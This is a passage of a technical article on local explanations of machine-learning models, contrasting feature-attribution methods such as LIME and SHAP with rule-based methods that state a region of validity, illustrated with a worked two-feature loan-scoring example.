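# Feature Importance and Scope in Local Explanations of Machine-Learning Models

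## What do feature weights and a region of validity each tell a reader?

A machine-learning model takes a row of inputs, its features, and returns an output. A credit model might take an applicant's income, debts and years in work and return a score, which the lender uses to approve or refuse the application. Many models combine their features in ways too complicated for even their developers to follow. An explanation that relies only on feeding such a model inputs and observing its outputs treats it as a *black-box model*. A global explanation describes how the model behaves as a whole, while a *local explanation* accounts for one output, such as the refusal of one applicant. The row of inputs that led to that output is the *explained instance*.

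A *feature attribution*, a common kind of local explanation, assigns each feature a signed number for its contribution to the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as distributing credit or blame for a prediction among the inputs, and treat it as one narrow branch of explanation alongside examples, counterfactuals and rules. Molnar, in the textbook chapter *Shapley Values*, gives the example of a flat for which a model predicts a price of €300,000, against an average of €310,000 for all flats. The nearby park contributes €30,000, the floor area €10,000, the second-floor position nothing, and a ban on cats −€50,000. These contributions add up to −€10,000, the difference between the flat's predicted price and the average.

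Another kind of explanation is an if-then rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, trained a model made of 400 decision trees to predict which loans on the website Lending Club would go bad, then explained single predictions with such rules. One rule predicts a bad loan when the FICO score (a common American credit score) is 649 or less. Another predicts a good loan when the score is between 649 and 699 and the loan amount is between $5,400 and $10,000. A rule's *precision* is the share of inputs satisfying the rule for which the model gives the output the rule states; Ribeiro and colleagues required at least 95%. Its *coverage* is the share of all inputs, under some stated distribution, that satisfy the rule.

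The owner of the flat can see from the feature weights that the cat ban lowered the predicted price more than the park raised it, but not whether the same amounts would apply to the flat next door. A region of validity identifies which other borrowers can expect the same prediction as a borrower with a FICO score of 600. It doesn't measure how far the score moved the model's output.

### A region and a simple function

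*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proposes a general form of local explanation that can include both feature weights and a region of validity. In this form, a local explanation of a model f at an instance x is a pair (R, g). The *region of validity*, R, is a region of the input space that contains x, and the *surrogate*, g, is a simple function that approximates f on R.

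Rules like those of Ribeiro and colleagues fit the form directly. R is a box, meaning a range for each feature, and g is a constant that gives the same label everywhere in the box. Gradients fit with a little interpretation. A gradient lists how fast the output changes as each feature changes, so it can be treated as a linear g that holds in some small ball around x. LIME can be treated in much the same way, since it fits a linear model to the black box's outputs on altered copies of the instance. In both cases R is only implicit, because the user gets the coefficients without the boundary of the ball. Shapley values, the weights in the example of the flat, do not fit at all. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say it is unclear which region or local function they would correspond to.

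The surrogate's *fidelity* is how well g imitates f on R, so a fidelity figure means little unless the reader knows R. If R contains only the explained instance, a constant g that repeats the model's output has perfect fidelity but explains nothing. If R is the whole input space, g would have to imitate f everywhere, which would make f unnecessary. Useful surrogates cover a region between these extremes. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) described the choice as a three-way trade-off between the surrogate's simplicity, its accuracy and the size of the domain it describes.

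Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) give a more general version in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*. They require an explanation of f on a region to keep its complexity under a set limit and its error on the region within a small margin of the lowest error that any candidate of its type could reach. On a large region, the best linear surrogate may still fit f poorly, yet it would meet the error condition. Anyone who wants to rely on the weights therefore also needs an absolute limit on the error.

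### Three meanings of "scope"

Much of the literature uses "scope" to mean whether an explanation is local or global. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) has a section and a column titled "Scope", and the column marks each method as local or as both local and global. *Explainable Human Activity Recognition* (2026), a review of models that recognise what people are doing from sensor data, uses the word in the same way. This label is too coarse for the present subject because Carrillo and colleagues mark LIME, SHAP (the best-known way of computing Shapley values) and Anchors all as local, although only Anchors comes with a stated region.

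Scope could also mean the range of questions an explanation helps to answer. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) matched types of methods with questions users ask, such as why, why not and what if. The later *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) pairs feature importance with "Why?" and counterfactuals, which are changed inputs that would have led to a different output, with "How to be that?".

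Scope here means the region of inputs for which an explanation holds. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) provides a form for assessing a system, with separate parts for global and local explanations, a list of question types, and a box to tick if local explanations indicate their "scope of generalisation". In its example, salary is the key factor in a loan decision, but only as long as certain other factors stay within a certain range.

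The local–global sense of scope is related to the region sense. In the definitions of Fossemò and colleagues, global and local explanations differ only in the region they cover, which is either all the inputs that matter for the task or a ball around one instance. A region can also be between these in size, and Molnar's *Methods Overview* calls a global method "regional" when someone runs it on a subset of the data.

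Mittelstadt and colleagues use Newtonian mechanics to explain why the region of validity matters. Newtonian mechanics is good enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers can use it safely because they know roughly where it fails. Someone given a simplified model of a black box likewise needs to know where the model is reliable, where it fails, and where nobody has checked.

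### A loan model with two inputs

Suppose a lender scores applicants on two inputs, x1 and x2. They could be income and savings, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all applicants both inputs are uniform on that scale and independent of each other. The score is

f = x1 + 2·max(0, x2 − 0.5)

and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. Savings count for nothing up to the midpoint and count double above it. The applicant has x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4, scores 0.6, and gets the loan.

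At this point the gradient is (1, 0). A small rise in x1 raises the score by the same amount, and a small change in x2 doesn't affect the score.

Shapley values differ because they compare the applicant with a reference population. The population's average score is 0.75, with 0.5 from x1 and 0.25 from x2. Fixing x1 at the applicant's 0.6, while x2 varies as it does in the population, raises the average to 0.85. Then fixing x2 at the applicant's 0.4 lowers it to 0.60. So x1 contributes +0.10 and x2 contributes −0.25, which add up to −0.15, the difference between the applicant's score of 0.60 and the average of 0.75. Fixing x2 first gives the same contributions because this model adds the effects of its inputs. In models where the order matters, the Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all orders.

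The gradient gives x2, the applicant's savings, no weight, while the Shapley values give it the larger weight. Both are correct. The gradient measures how the prediction changes if the applicant's savings change slightly, while the Shapley value reflects the applicant's lack of the bonus that the average applicant gets from savings. Molnar warns against reading one as the other, because Shapley values are not local in the sense of describing a neighbourhood around the applicant, and a positive value does not mean that raising the feature would raise the prediction.

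The contributions also depend on the reference population. If the applicant is compared only with people whose x2 is below 0.5, the contributions become +0.10 and 0. Sarpong and Commey show the same kind of dependence with an even smaller model, f = x1·x2, at the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a chosen baseline to the input, gives the weights (½, ½) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0). The two results decompose different comparisons, so one doesn't show that the other is wrong.

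The rule "if x1 ≥ 0.5, approve" applies to the same applicant. The savings term can never be negative, so the rule has no exceptions. Its precision is 100% and its coverage is 50%. No other box around this applicant has higher coverage without including refusals. Loosening the rule to x1 ≥ 0.4 raises coverage to 60% and cuts precision to about 91%.

The gradient also yields a surrogate, g = x1, which matches the score exactly at the applicant's position. It leaves out the savings term, so its error is the size of that term. If an error of 0.1 is acceptable, the surrogate is accurate enough wherever x2 is at most 0.55, which covers 55% of applicants.

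### Where the decision stays the same and where the weights stay accurate

The example now has two regions, which divide the population by different features. On a plot with x1 on the horizontal axis and x2 on the vertical axis, the rule holds in the right half and the surrogate holds in the lower 55%. Four applicants cover every combination of being inside or outside each region.

| Applicant (x1, x2) | Score f | Decision | Surrogate g | Error of g | Rule applies | g within 0.1 |
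|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.6 | approved | 0.6 | 0 | yes | yes |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 1.7 | approved | 0.9 | 0.8 | yes | no |
| (0.2, 0.3) | 0.2 | refused | 0.2 | 0 | no | yes |
| (0.2, 0.9) | 1.0 | approved | 0.2 | 0.8 | no | no |

A reader who reuses the weights throughout the rule's region will be off by more than 0.1 for 45% of the people in it, and by as much as 1.0 at the top of the savings scale. It is just as bad to assume that the rule's decision holds wherever the weights are accurate. The weights are accurate for everyone with x2 at or below 0.55, but the lender refuses about half of those people.

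The choice of fidelity measure can hide this difference. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg work with classifiers, so they measure error as the share of inputs in R on which g and f give different labels. If g = x1 is turned into a classifier that approves at 0.5, it makes the same decision as the lender's model on every input in the rule's region. Its fidelity there is perfect by this measure, although its scores are off by up to 1.0 and its weight of zero on x2 is badly wrong for the better savers. For a model that returns a number, they suggest a mean-squared difference, which would expose the error.

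Weights also depend on the region used to fit them. A linear surrogate fitted to the whole population by least squares is g = x1 + x2 − 0.25. The weight on x2 is now 1 instead of 0, although the model and the applicant are the same. This surrogate is never off by more than 0.25, which may be good enough for a rough picture of the lender's policy. For the applicant, it gives 0.75 where the true score is 0.6, and it suggests that saving a little more would help, which is false until x2 passes 0.5. It has the lowest squared error of any linear surrogate for that region, so it meets the error condition of Fossemò and colleagues.

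The two regions also depend on different settings. If the reader tightens the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.02, the surrogate's region shrinks to x2 ≤ 0.51 and the rule doesn't change. If the lender lowers the approval threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, the rule for this applicant widens to x1 ≥ 0.3 and its coverage rises to 70%. The weights and the region where they are accurate stay the same, because the score has not changed.

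## Why do attribution methods rarely say where they apply?

In the loan example, the surrogate g = x1 is accurate to within 0.1 wherever x2 is at most 0.55. That boundary came from the model's formula. Someone querying a black box doesn't have the formula and would normally use an attribution method, but the common ones return weights without a boundary.

### LIME's kernel and bins

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), two years before they published Anchors. LIME makes altered copies of the explained instance, queries the black box on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the instance. It then fits a linear model with few non-zero weights to the outputs. Formally, it picks the surrogate g that minimises

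L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Ω(g) penalizes complexity, and L is the sum of the squared differences between f and g over the copies, each multiplied by the copy's weight, π = exp(−D²/σ²). D is the copy's distance from the instance, and σ is the *kernel width*.

The kernel width controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. The weights never reach zero, so the neighbourhood has no boundary, and LIME sets no limit on the error at any distance. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how faithful the surrogate is on the altered copies and showing the user the result. That would help, but a single score for all the copies can be good even when the surrogate fits badly on one side of the instance.

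Tabular data adds another step, which Garreau and von Luxburg analyse in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020). LIME cuts each feature into bins, by default at the quartiles of the training data. To make a copy, it picks a random bin for each feature and then a value inside that bin. In place of each value, the linear model receives a 1 if the copy is in the same bin as the instance and a 0 otherwise.

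For the loan model, the bin boundaries are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The applicant at (0.6, 0.4) is in the 0.5 to 0.75 bin for x1 and the 0.25 to 0.5 bin for x2. The average x1 is 0.625 in the applicant's bin and about 0.46 across the other three, so x1 gets a weight of +0.17. The savings term is zero in the applicant's bin and averages 0.33 across the others, so x2 gets a weight of −0.33. With an intercept of 0.79, the surrogate's score for the applicant is 0.625, and the true score is 0.6. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the local error of tabular LIME generally stays above zero, even when the model is linear.

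The bins do outline a region. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (2020), Sokol and Flach note that an explanation of this type applies to every input in the same box of bins. The applicant's box contains 6.25% of all applicants. Inside it, the surrogate gives 0.625 while the true score ranges from 0.5 to 0.75, so the error is at most 0.125. The box could therefore serve as a region with an error bound, but LIME does not compute the bound.

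The box's position is also somewhat arbitrary. Sokol and Flach object that quartile bins are based on the density of the data rather than on where the model's output changes, and that people commonly reuse one set of bins for every instance in a dataset. They also object to grouping all the other bins together. In the loan example, "not in the bin" covers both applicants with x1 below 0.5 and applicants with x1 above 0.75, so the +0.17 is an average over two groups whose x1 values lie on either side of the applicant's.

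In LIME's default implementation, distance depends only on how many bins fail to match, so the kernel width is not a radius. For the loan model, changing the width has no effect on the weights if there are enough copies and no complexity penalty. The kernel scales down every copy outside the applicant's x1 bin by the same factor, so the average score of those copies stays the same.

The default width is ¾√n for n features. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, say that this is too large to be truly local, and arithmetic supports them. With 13 features and four equally likely bins for each, a random copy shares 3.25 bins with the instance on average. Weighting the copies at the default width raises that average only to about 3.6. Only about one copy in 67 million falls in the instance's own box, so a run with a few thousand copies contains almost no direct evidence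 about it.

Garreau and von Luxburg use ordinary distance in their analysis, where the width does matter. They prove that when the model is linear, LIME's weights are on average proportional to the model's true slopes. For certain widths, however, the weight on an important feature drops to zero. This happens when the weighted average of the copies is exactly in the middle of the instance's bin, because the copies inside and outside the bin then have the same average value. Changing the width moves that weighted average between the instance and the mean of the training data, so some widths can put it in the middle. A very narrow width causes a different problem, because only copies that match the instance in every bin keep any weight, and the fit becomes a constant.

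*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists 13 successors to LIME besides its own, and most of their improvements concern fidelity or stability. The paper measures fidelity with R², the share of the variation in the black box's outputs on the altered copies that the surrogate accounts for. R² doesn't translate into an error bound. A surrogate with a high R² can still have errors too large to accept if the model is steep, and one with tiny errors can have a low R² if the model is nearly flat.

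### Shapley values compare distant inputs

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), has a deeper difficulty. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when the features in a set S have the instance's values and the rest are unknown. With M features in total, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

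The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The last bracket is the change in expected output from learning feature i once S is known. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values meet three conditions, none of which concerns nearby inputs. The first is that the values and the average output must add up to the model's output at the instance. The second is that a missing feature must get a value of zero. The third is that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, the feature's Shapley value must not go down.

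The formula gives every size of S the same total weight, so with 20 features, half of the weight goes to comparisons in which fewer than ten features have the instance's values and the rest vary across the population. Many of these inputs look nothing like the instance. SHAP usually simplifies further by treating the features as independent, which can create combinations that never occur in the data.

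The same pattern appears in Kernel SHAP, which computes the values with a weighted linear regression much like LIME's. Its surrogate takes a row of switches, one for each feature, which are on if the feature has the instance's value and off if it is unknown. LIME's kernel gives more weight to rows close to the instance, but the SHAP kernel is symmetric. With four features, a row with one switch on has a weight of 0.25, the same as a row with three on, and a row with two on has a weight of 0.125. The weight is infinite when all the switches are on or all are off, which forces the surrogate to match the model's output at the instance and the average output when nothing is known, but it is only a best fit for the other rows.

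This surrogate cannot make a prediction for a neighbour, because its inputs only record whether each of the two features is on or off. For the loan applicant, its four possible outputs are 0.75, 0.85, 0.50 and 0.60, and none is a prediction for someone with x1 = 0.65. Running SHAP again for that person gives x1 a value of +0.15 instead of +0.10.

Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. The SHAP value therefore changes whenever the feature does, even though the coefficient is correct over the whole input space. Someone could still define a region as the inputs whose SHAP values stay within some distance of those of the instance being explained, but that region would show how stable the values are, not where a simple function approximates the model.

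### Gradients and MAPLE

A gradient does come with a surrogate, the line or plane tangent to the model's output at the instance. If the model is smooth there, the definition of a derivative guarantees that the approximation is good for small enough steps, but not how small they must be. In the loan example, applicants at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.499) have the same gradient, (1, 0), but savings can rise by 0.1 before the approximation starts to fail for the first applicant and by only 0.001 for the second. Gradients are even less informative for models made of decision trees. The output of these models is constant between thresholds, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, however much the features matter.

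MAPLE comes closest to describing the neighbourhood its explanations are based on. In *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018) train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to reproduce the black box's outputs. In each tree, the training points in the same leaf, or group, as the explained instance split one unit of weight equally, and a point's final weight is its average over the trees. Suppose there are two trees, and the instance shares its leaf with four training points in one and two in the other. A point in both leaves gets ½ × (¼ + ½) = 0.375, a point only in the larger leaf gets 0.125, and a point in neither gets 0. MAPLE then fits a linear model to the weighted points, using only the features that do most to separate the outputs at the trees' first splits.

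Trees tend to split where the output changes, so this neighbourhood stretches over flat areas and stops at sudden jumps. Plumb and colleagues showed this with 200 artificial points with five features, where the output was a step function of one feature plus noise. Near the step, the 20 most heavily weighted points were not centred on the instance, so a user could tell that a jump was close. They also propose that users should not apply an old explanation to a new input that would be very unlikely among that explanation's weighted points.

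But they don't give a cut-off for "very unlikely" or the error a user can expect within that cut-off. A large weight means that the trees often group two inputs together, but the linear fit may still be poor there.

The comparison with LIME in the same paper shows that which method is more faithful depends on how far from the instance the user intends to go. Plumb and colleagues scaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1, drew new inputs around each instance, and checked how well each explanation predicted the black box's output on them. When the new inputs had a spread of 0.1, MAPLE had a lower error than LIME on seven of eight datasets. At a spread of 0.25, MAPLE was significantly better on four datasets, and LIME was significantly better on the three with the most features.

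### The cost of a wider region

Any linear surrogate of a curved model gets worse as its region grows. Take a model with one feature and a second derivative of 0.4 everywhere. At a distance r from the instance, the model's output has curved away from the tangent line by

½ × 0.4 × r² = 0.2r²

With a tolerance of 0.05, the radius r can be at most 0.5. Doubling it to 1 quadruples the worst error to 0.2, while halving the error from 0.05 to 0.025 requires a radius of about 0.35. For any smooth model, the tangent's worst error is likewise at most half the largest second derivative times the square of the radius.

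A line fitted to the whole region can do somewhat better than the tangent. Raising the tangent by 0.05 balances the errors in the middle against those at the edges, which increases the radius for the same tolerance from 0.5 to about 0.71. But the surrogate is then off by 0.05 at the explained instance, and its worst error still grows with the square of the radius.

The region shrinks quickly as the number of features grows. Suppose there are 20 independent features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and the model curves in each one as before, with no interactions. At a corner of a box around the instance, all 20 errors add up, so the box can extend only 0.11 in each direction if the worst error is to stay within 0.05. It covers about one input in ten trillion. Real features are correlated and most models are nearly flat in many directions, so the region usually covers a larger share of inputs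 than this, but a reader who wants a strict bound on the worst error over many features should expect a small region.

The square rule requires a smooth model. In the loan example, the gradient's surrogate is exact up to x2 = 0.5; beyond that, its error grows by 2 per unit of x2. In a model with jumps, the error can exceed any tolerance as soon as the input crosses a threshold.

Shrestha and colleagues measured how kernel width affects LIME's error on a real wine dataset with 13 features. For a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probability model, the root-mean-square error of LIME's surrogate on the predicted probabilities was 0.009 at a width of 0.1, 0.103 at 0.5 and 0.258 at 1.0. The error grew more slowly than under the square rule, as one would expect, since these are average errors and a probability cannot keep curving in one direction. For a random forest on the same data, the error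 at the narrowest width was 0.041, more than four times that of naive Bayes, and it fell slightly between 0.5 and 1.0.

At LIME's default width, about 2.7 for this dataset, the naive Bayes error was 0.652. Always answering 0.5, whatever the features, would do better, because that answer can never be off by more than 0.5. Linearity does not account for all of the error, because LEMON, a LIME variant that also fits a linear surrogate but samples directly from a ball around the instance, had an error of 0.303 at the same width. Shrestha and colleagues' method, which fits a surrogate made of joined straight pieces, had an error of 0.245.

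### What a stated region requires

So a linear explanation can include a statement of where it applies, but someone has to supply three things to produce it. None of the methods discussed here (LIME, SHAP, gradients and MAPLE) requires all three.

One is a tolerance, in the units of the model's output, and a decision about whether it limits the worst or the average error. This choice matters because, in the one-feature example with a radius of 0.5, the tangent's worst error is 0.05 but its average error is only about 0.017. None of the four methods takes a tolerance as an input.

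Saying where an explanation applies also requires a distribution over inputs, because an average error or a coverage figure has no meaning without one. LIME, SHAP and MAPLE all use a distribution, but they use it to compute the weights. LIME's altered copies in particular may poorly represent the applicants a lender will see.

Finally, checking a region takes extra queries to the black box, on inputs that weren't used to fit the surrogate. If someone fixes a region, draws 300 inputs from it at random and finds the surrogate's error within the tolerance on all of them, they can be 95% confident that the error exceeds the tolerance on no more than about 1% of the region's inputs. This test doesn't bound the worst error, because the black box's output could change sharply between the queried inputs, however many there are. A worst-case bound needs an assumption about the model, such as a limit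 on its curvature. Certified regions rest on sampling tests like this one or on proofs that use such assumptions.

Checking where an explanation applies requires additional model queries, but often a manageable number. To score each explanation in their experiments, Shrestha and colleagues drew 50,000 new inputs within a known radius of the instance and compared the surrogate with the model on all of them. This provides most of the information needed to report a region and the average error within it. They used the results to compare methods and published averages over whole datasets. With the same figures for a single instance, a user could judge how far to trust the weights in its explanation.

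### Attribution graphs in language models

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models face a similar problem with *attribution graphs*, which trace the steps from one prompt to the model's next word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, builds each graph by replacing parts of the model with more readable components, adding corrections so that the outputs match exactly on that prompt, and freezing the attention patterns, which control how information moves between words. The paper compares the result to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), calls its case studies "existence proofs". The researchers suspect that similar mechanisms operate on other prompts but "cannot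 guarantee it", and they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When the same components recur across prompts, they treat the overlap as a lower bound on how far a mechanism generalises, since different components may do the same job. Later work compares more prompts. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) pools graphs over several phrasings of one fact to reduce the noise of relying on a single prompt. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces internal concepts such as toxicity and finds that the graphs for different prompts share a core but differ around it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related technique to extract 75 circuits from five models on a copying task with words of different frequency. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but the researchers found no reliable evidence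 that they computed different things. A graph that changes with the prompt may therefore still describe the same mechanism, so it is hard to judge from a graph's shape alone how widely it applies.

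## Why do rule methods state a region but give no weights?

LIME fits slopes but doesn't give the range over which they hold. Rule methods fix an output, such as "approve", and look for conditions under which the model keeps returning it. Those conditions define the region of validity, so every rule comes with one. Rule methods differ in how freely the region's sides can move and in how they check that the output stays the same inside it.

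### How Anchors builds a rule

Anchors, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on the Lending Club loans, finds its rules by sampling. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, restate its definitions. A candidate condition fixes one feature at the explained instance's value. Users normally sort numeric features into bins first, and the condition is then that an input falls in the same bin as the instance. A rule r joins one or more conditions with "and". The *perturbation distribution*, D, generates altered copies z of the instance x, and Anchors measures both precision and coverage on these copies:

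precision(r) = P( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies r )

coverage(r) = P( z satisfies r )

Anchors can only estimate a rule's precision from a sample of copies, so it needs a confidence level as well as a threshold. Out of all the rules that the instance satisfies, it aims for the one with the greatest coverage that meets

P( precision(r) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

The threshold τ is 0.95 by default, and δ is the accepted risk that the sample makes a rule look better than it is. If δ is 0.05 and the black box gives every copy the instance's label, 59 copies are enough for a single rule, because a rule with a precision below 95% would produce that result less than 5% of the time. If only 96% of the copies get that label, a standard bound requires about 2,700 copies for the same confidence.

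The search starts with an empty rule, which every input satisfies. It adds each candidate condition in turn and estimates the precision of each resulting rule, using the KL-LUCB algorithm to decide how many copies to query. If any rules pass, Anchors returns the one with the greatest coverage. Otherwise it keeps the most precise rule and tries adding another condition.

For the loan applicant at (0.6, 0.4), the empty rule has a precision of 69% because the lender approves 69% of all applicants. With quartile bins, requiring x2 to be between 0.25 and 0.5 lowers the precision to 50%. Requiring x1 to be between 0.5 and 0.75 raises it to 100%, so Anchors returns that rule. Its coverage is 25%, half that of "if x1 ≥ 0.5, approve", because the bin ends at 0.75 even though the lender also approves all applicants with higher x1.

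The search can also miss the best rule because it stops at the shortest rule that passes, and a longer one may cover more. A single condition on a rare value might cover 5% of inputs, while two conditions that each hold for half of the inputs could cover 25% together. Anchors can keep several partial rules at each step instead of one, which makes such misses less likely, but they can still happen.

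This sampling is slow. Yu and colleagues report that a single explanation can take several hours in some settings. Their version stores the broad, imprecise rules from early in each search and later adapts them to similar inputs. The adapted rules must still pass the same precision test. When they used it to explain the language model Llama 3 (8B), their version was 8.74 times as fast as the original method and needed 87% fewer samples.

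A rule's precision also depends on D. In the loan example, the precision of about 91% for "if x1 ≥ 0.4, approve" assumes that savings are uniform between 0 and 1. If every applicant had savings below 0.5, the rule's precision would be 83%, and if every applicant had savings above 0.55, it would be 100%. The same rule for the same model would therefore meet a 95% threshold only in the last of these three populations.

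### Boxes with adjustable sides

Anchors either lets a feature take any value or requires it to match the instance's own value or bin. *Interpretable Regional Descriptors* (Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2023) proposes *hyperbox descriptors*, which give each numeric feature its own interval and each categorical feature its own set of allowed categories. The user chooses a range for the prediction, and the method looks for the largest box around the instance in which every prediction stays in that range. Using a range means the method also works for models that return a number, where few other inputs would give exactly the same output.

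Their example is a 22-year-old woman who wants to borrow €4,000 for a car. The model rates her as a moderate risk, and the bank turns her down. The table lists five of the nine features. The joint box allows all of them to change at once, while each single-feature interval allows one feature to change and holds the others at her values.

| Feature | Customer | Joint box | Single-feature interval | Range in the data |
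|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 22 | 19–22 | 19–75 | 19–75 |
| Credit amount (€) | 4,000 | 4,000–5,389 | 2,127–8,424 | 276–18,424 |
| Duration (months) | 30 | 26–33 | 6–44 | 6–72 |
| Checking account | moderate | little or moderate | little or moderate | little to rich |
| Savings | little | any | any | little to rich |

The bank could use the box to tell her that she would still have been a moderate risk with moderate savings. Her age shows how much the two kinds of interval can differ. She could be any age in the data and get the same rating if nothing else changed, but the box allows the other features to change too, and its age range stops at 22.

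Dandl and colleagues call a box *maximal* if no side can move outward without letting in a prediction outside the chosen range. They prove that in a maximal box, a feature the model doesn't use always has its full range. They also prove that if the box contains no exceptions, a feature that affects the prediction locally always has less than its full range. So savings, which can take any value in the box, have no local effect on this customer's rating, provided the box really has no exceptions.

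Finding the largest box is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Dandl and colleagues adapted three existing search methods and tested them on six datasets with four types of model. When they checked the boxes against newly sampled inputs, no method produced maximal boxes more than 43% of the time. A narrow interval may just mean that the search stopped early. Without post-processing, and with the training data used for the search, all three methods still had better coverage and precision than Anchors with 20 bins per numeric feature and a precision threshold of 1. They also made 184 queries to the model on average, compared with about 26,400 for Anchors. Post-processing improved the boxes for all the methods but added about 57,000 queries.

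### Rules that no past case contradicts

Sometimes the people who write an explanation can't query the model and only have a record of its past predictions. *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Rudin and Shaposhnik, 2019) introduces a type of rule for this situation, called a *summary-explanation*. The rule must apply to the explained instance, be simple, and be globally consistent, meaning that every past case in the record that satisfies it got the same prediction. The number of past cases that satisfy the rule is its *support*.

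*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit lines. For one applicant whom the model rated high risk, the rule has two conditions: an external risk estimate of at most 63 and a revolving balance of at least 73% of the credit limit. The model also predicted high risk for all 700 past applicants who meet both conditions (7.1% of the dataset). Chen and colleagues want to prevent a refused customer from finding someone who met the same rule and still got a loan.

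The method needs only the model's predictions, so its rules can mention features the model doesn't use. If everyone with a short credit history got a high-risk prediction, a rule linking the two would be true even if the model used something correlated with credit history instead. Rudin and Shaposhnik chose the name "summary-explanation" for this reason, and Chen and colleagues likewise say that the rules don't explain the model's computations.

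What we can infer about the next applicant from 700 matching cases depends on how the rule was chosen. If someone had fixed the rule first, then drawn 700 matching applicants at random and found no exceptions, they could be 95% confident that it fails for at most about 0.4% of such applicants. But the algorithm chose the rule because it had no exceptions among these cases, so the real failure rate could be higher. Many rules also have far less support. With binary features, Rudin and Shaposhnik found an average support of 778 on this dataset, but about one rule in ten had a support of 17 or less. Even for a rule fixed in advance, 17 matching cases without an exception would only justify 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 16%.

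Forbidding all exceptions also keeps the region small. Peng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining with Greater Support*, measured this on the same credit data with rules of up to four conditions. In samples of 1,000 cases, the best rule without exceptions had a typical support (geometric mean) of 30, and allowing up to 15% exceptions raised it to 156. With 10,000 cases, the typical support without exceptions was only 22, because a larger sample contains more cases that could contradict a rule. These figures are so far below 778 partly because a few very large values barely affect a geometric mean. They also tried a faster approximate search, which reached a typical support of 962 in the larger sample, but with 23% exceptions instead of the intended 15%.

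### Proofs over all inputs

A rule that passes a check on samples or past cases could still fail on an input that nobody tried. An *abductive explanation* removes this uncertainty with a logical proof. It is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the model's output whatever the other features are. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, define it for an instance v with the output c as a set of features S such that

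for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = c

and no feature can leave S without breaking the guarantee.

For the loan applicant at (0.6, 0.4), the abductive explanation is x1 = 0.6. The savings term is never negative, so anyone with that x1 scores at least 0.6. An instance can have more than one abductive explanation. The applicant at (0.9, 0.9) has two, because either x1 = 0.9 or x2 = 0.9 is enough for approval. An algorithm that tries to drop features one at a time returns one or the other, depending on which feature it tries first.

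Abductive explanations fix exact values, so they apply to very few other people. If x1 is continuous, the share of applicants with exactly 0.6 is zero. Izza and colleagues therefore widen each value to an interval, or a set of categories, as large as the proof allows. This gives an *inflated explanation*, which for the first loan applicant is the familiar rule x1 ≥ 0.5.

Their example is a model that grades students from four marks out of 10. The score is either 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework or the mark for an optional project, whichever is higher. A score from 7 up to 9 earns a B. A student with 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for the homework and 8 for the project scores 8. The abductive explanation is quiz = 5 and project = 8. The project mark keeps the score from falling below 8, and with a 5 in the quiz, even perfect exam and homework marks would raise it only to 8.5.

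The algorithm inflates this explanation by moving each mark in steps of 0.2 for as long as the proof holds. The quiz mark can rise to 6.6, where perfect exam and homework marks would give 8.98, but not to 6.8, where they would give 9.04 and an A. It can also fall to 0, because the project mark alone guarantees a B. The project mark can range from 7 to 8.8, so the inflated rule gives a B to every student with a project mark in that range and a quiz mark of at most 6.6.

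A proof requires a formal description of the model, so these methods do not treat it as a black box. The proofs take too long for some kinds of model but are manageable for random forests, partly because a forest compares each feature with a limited number of thresholds, and values between neighbouring thresholds are interchangeable. On 38 datasets, with forests of 100 trees, Izza and colleagues needed about 7 seconds on average for an inflated explanation, and 144 seconds on the slowest dataset. But the guarantee can require so many conditions that few readers could use the rule. The average explanation used 2.2 of 9 features on the lending data and 35.9 of 60 on a dataset of sonar signals.

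### One rule under three checks

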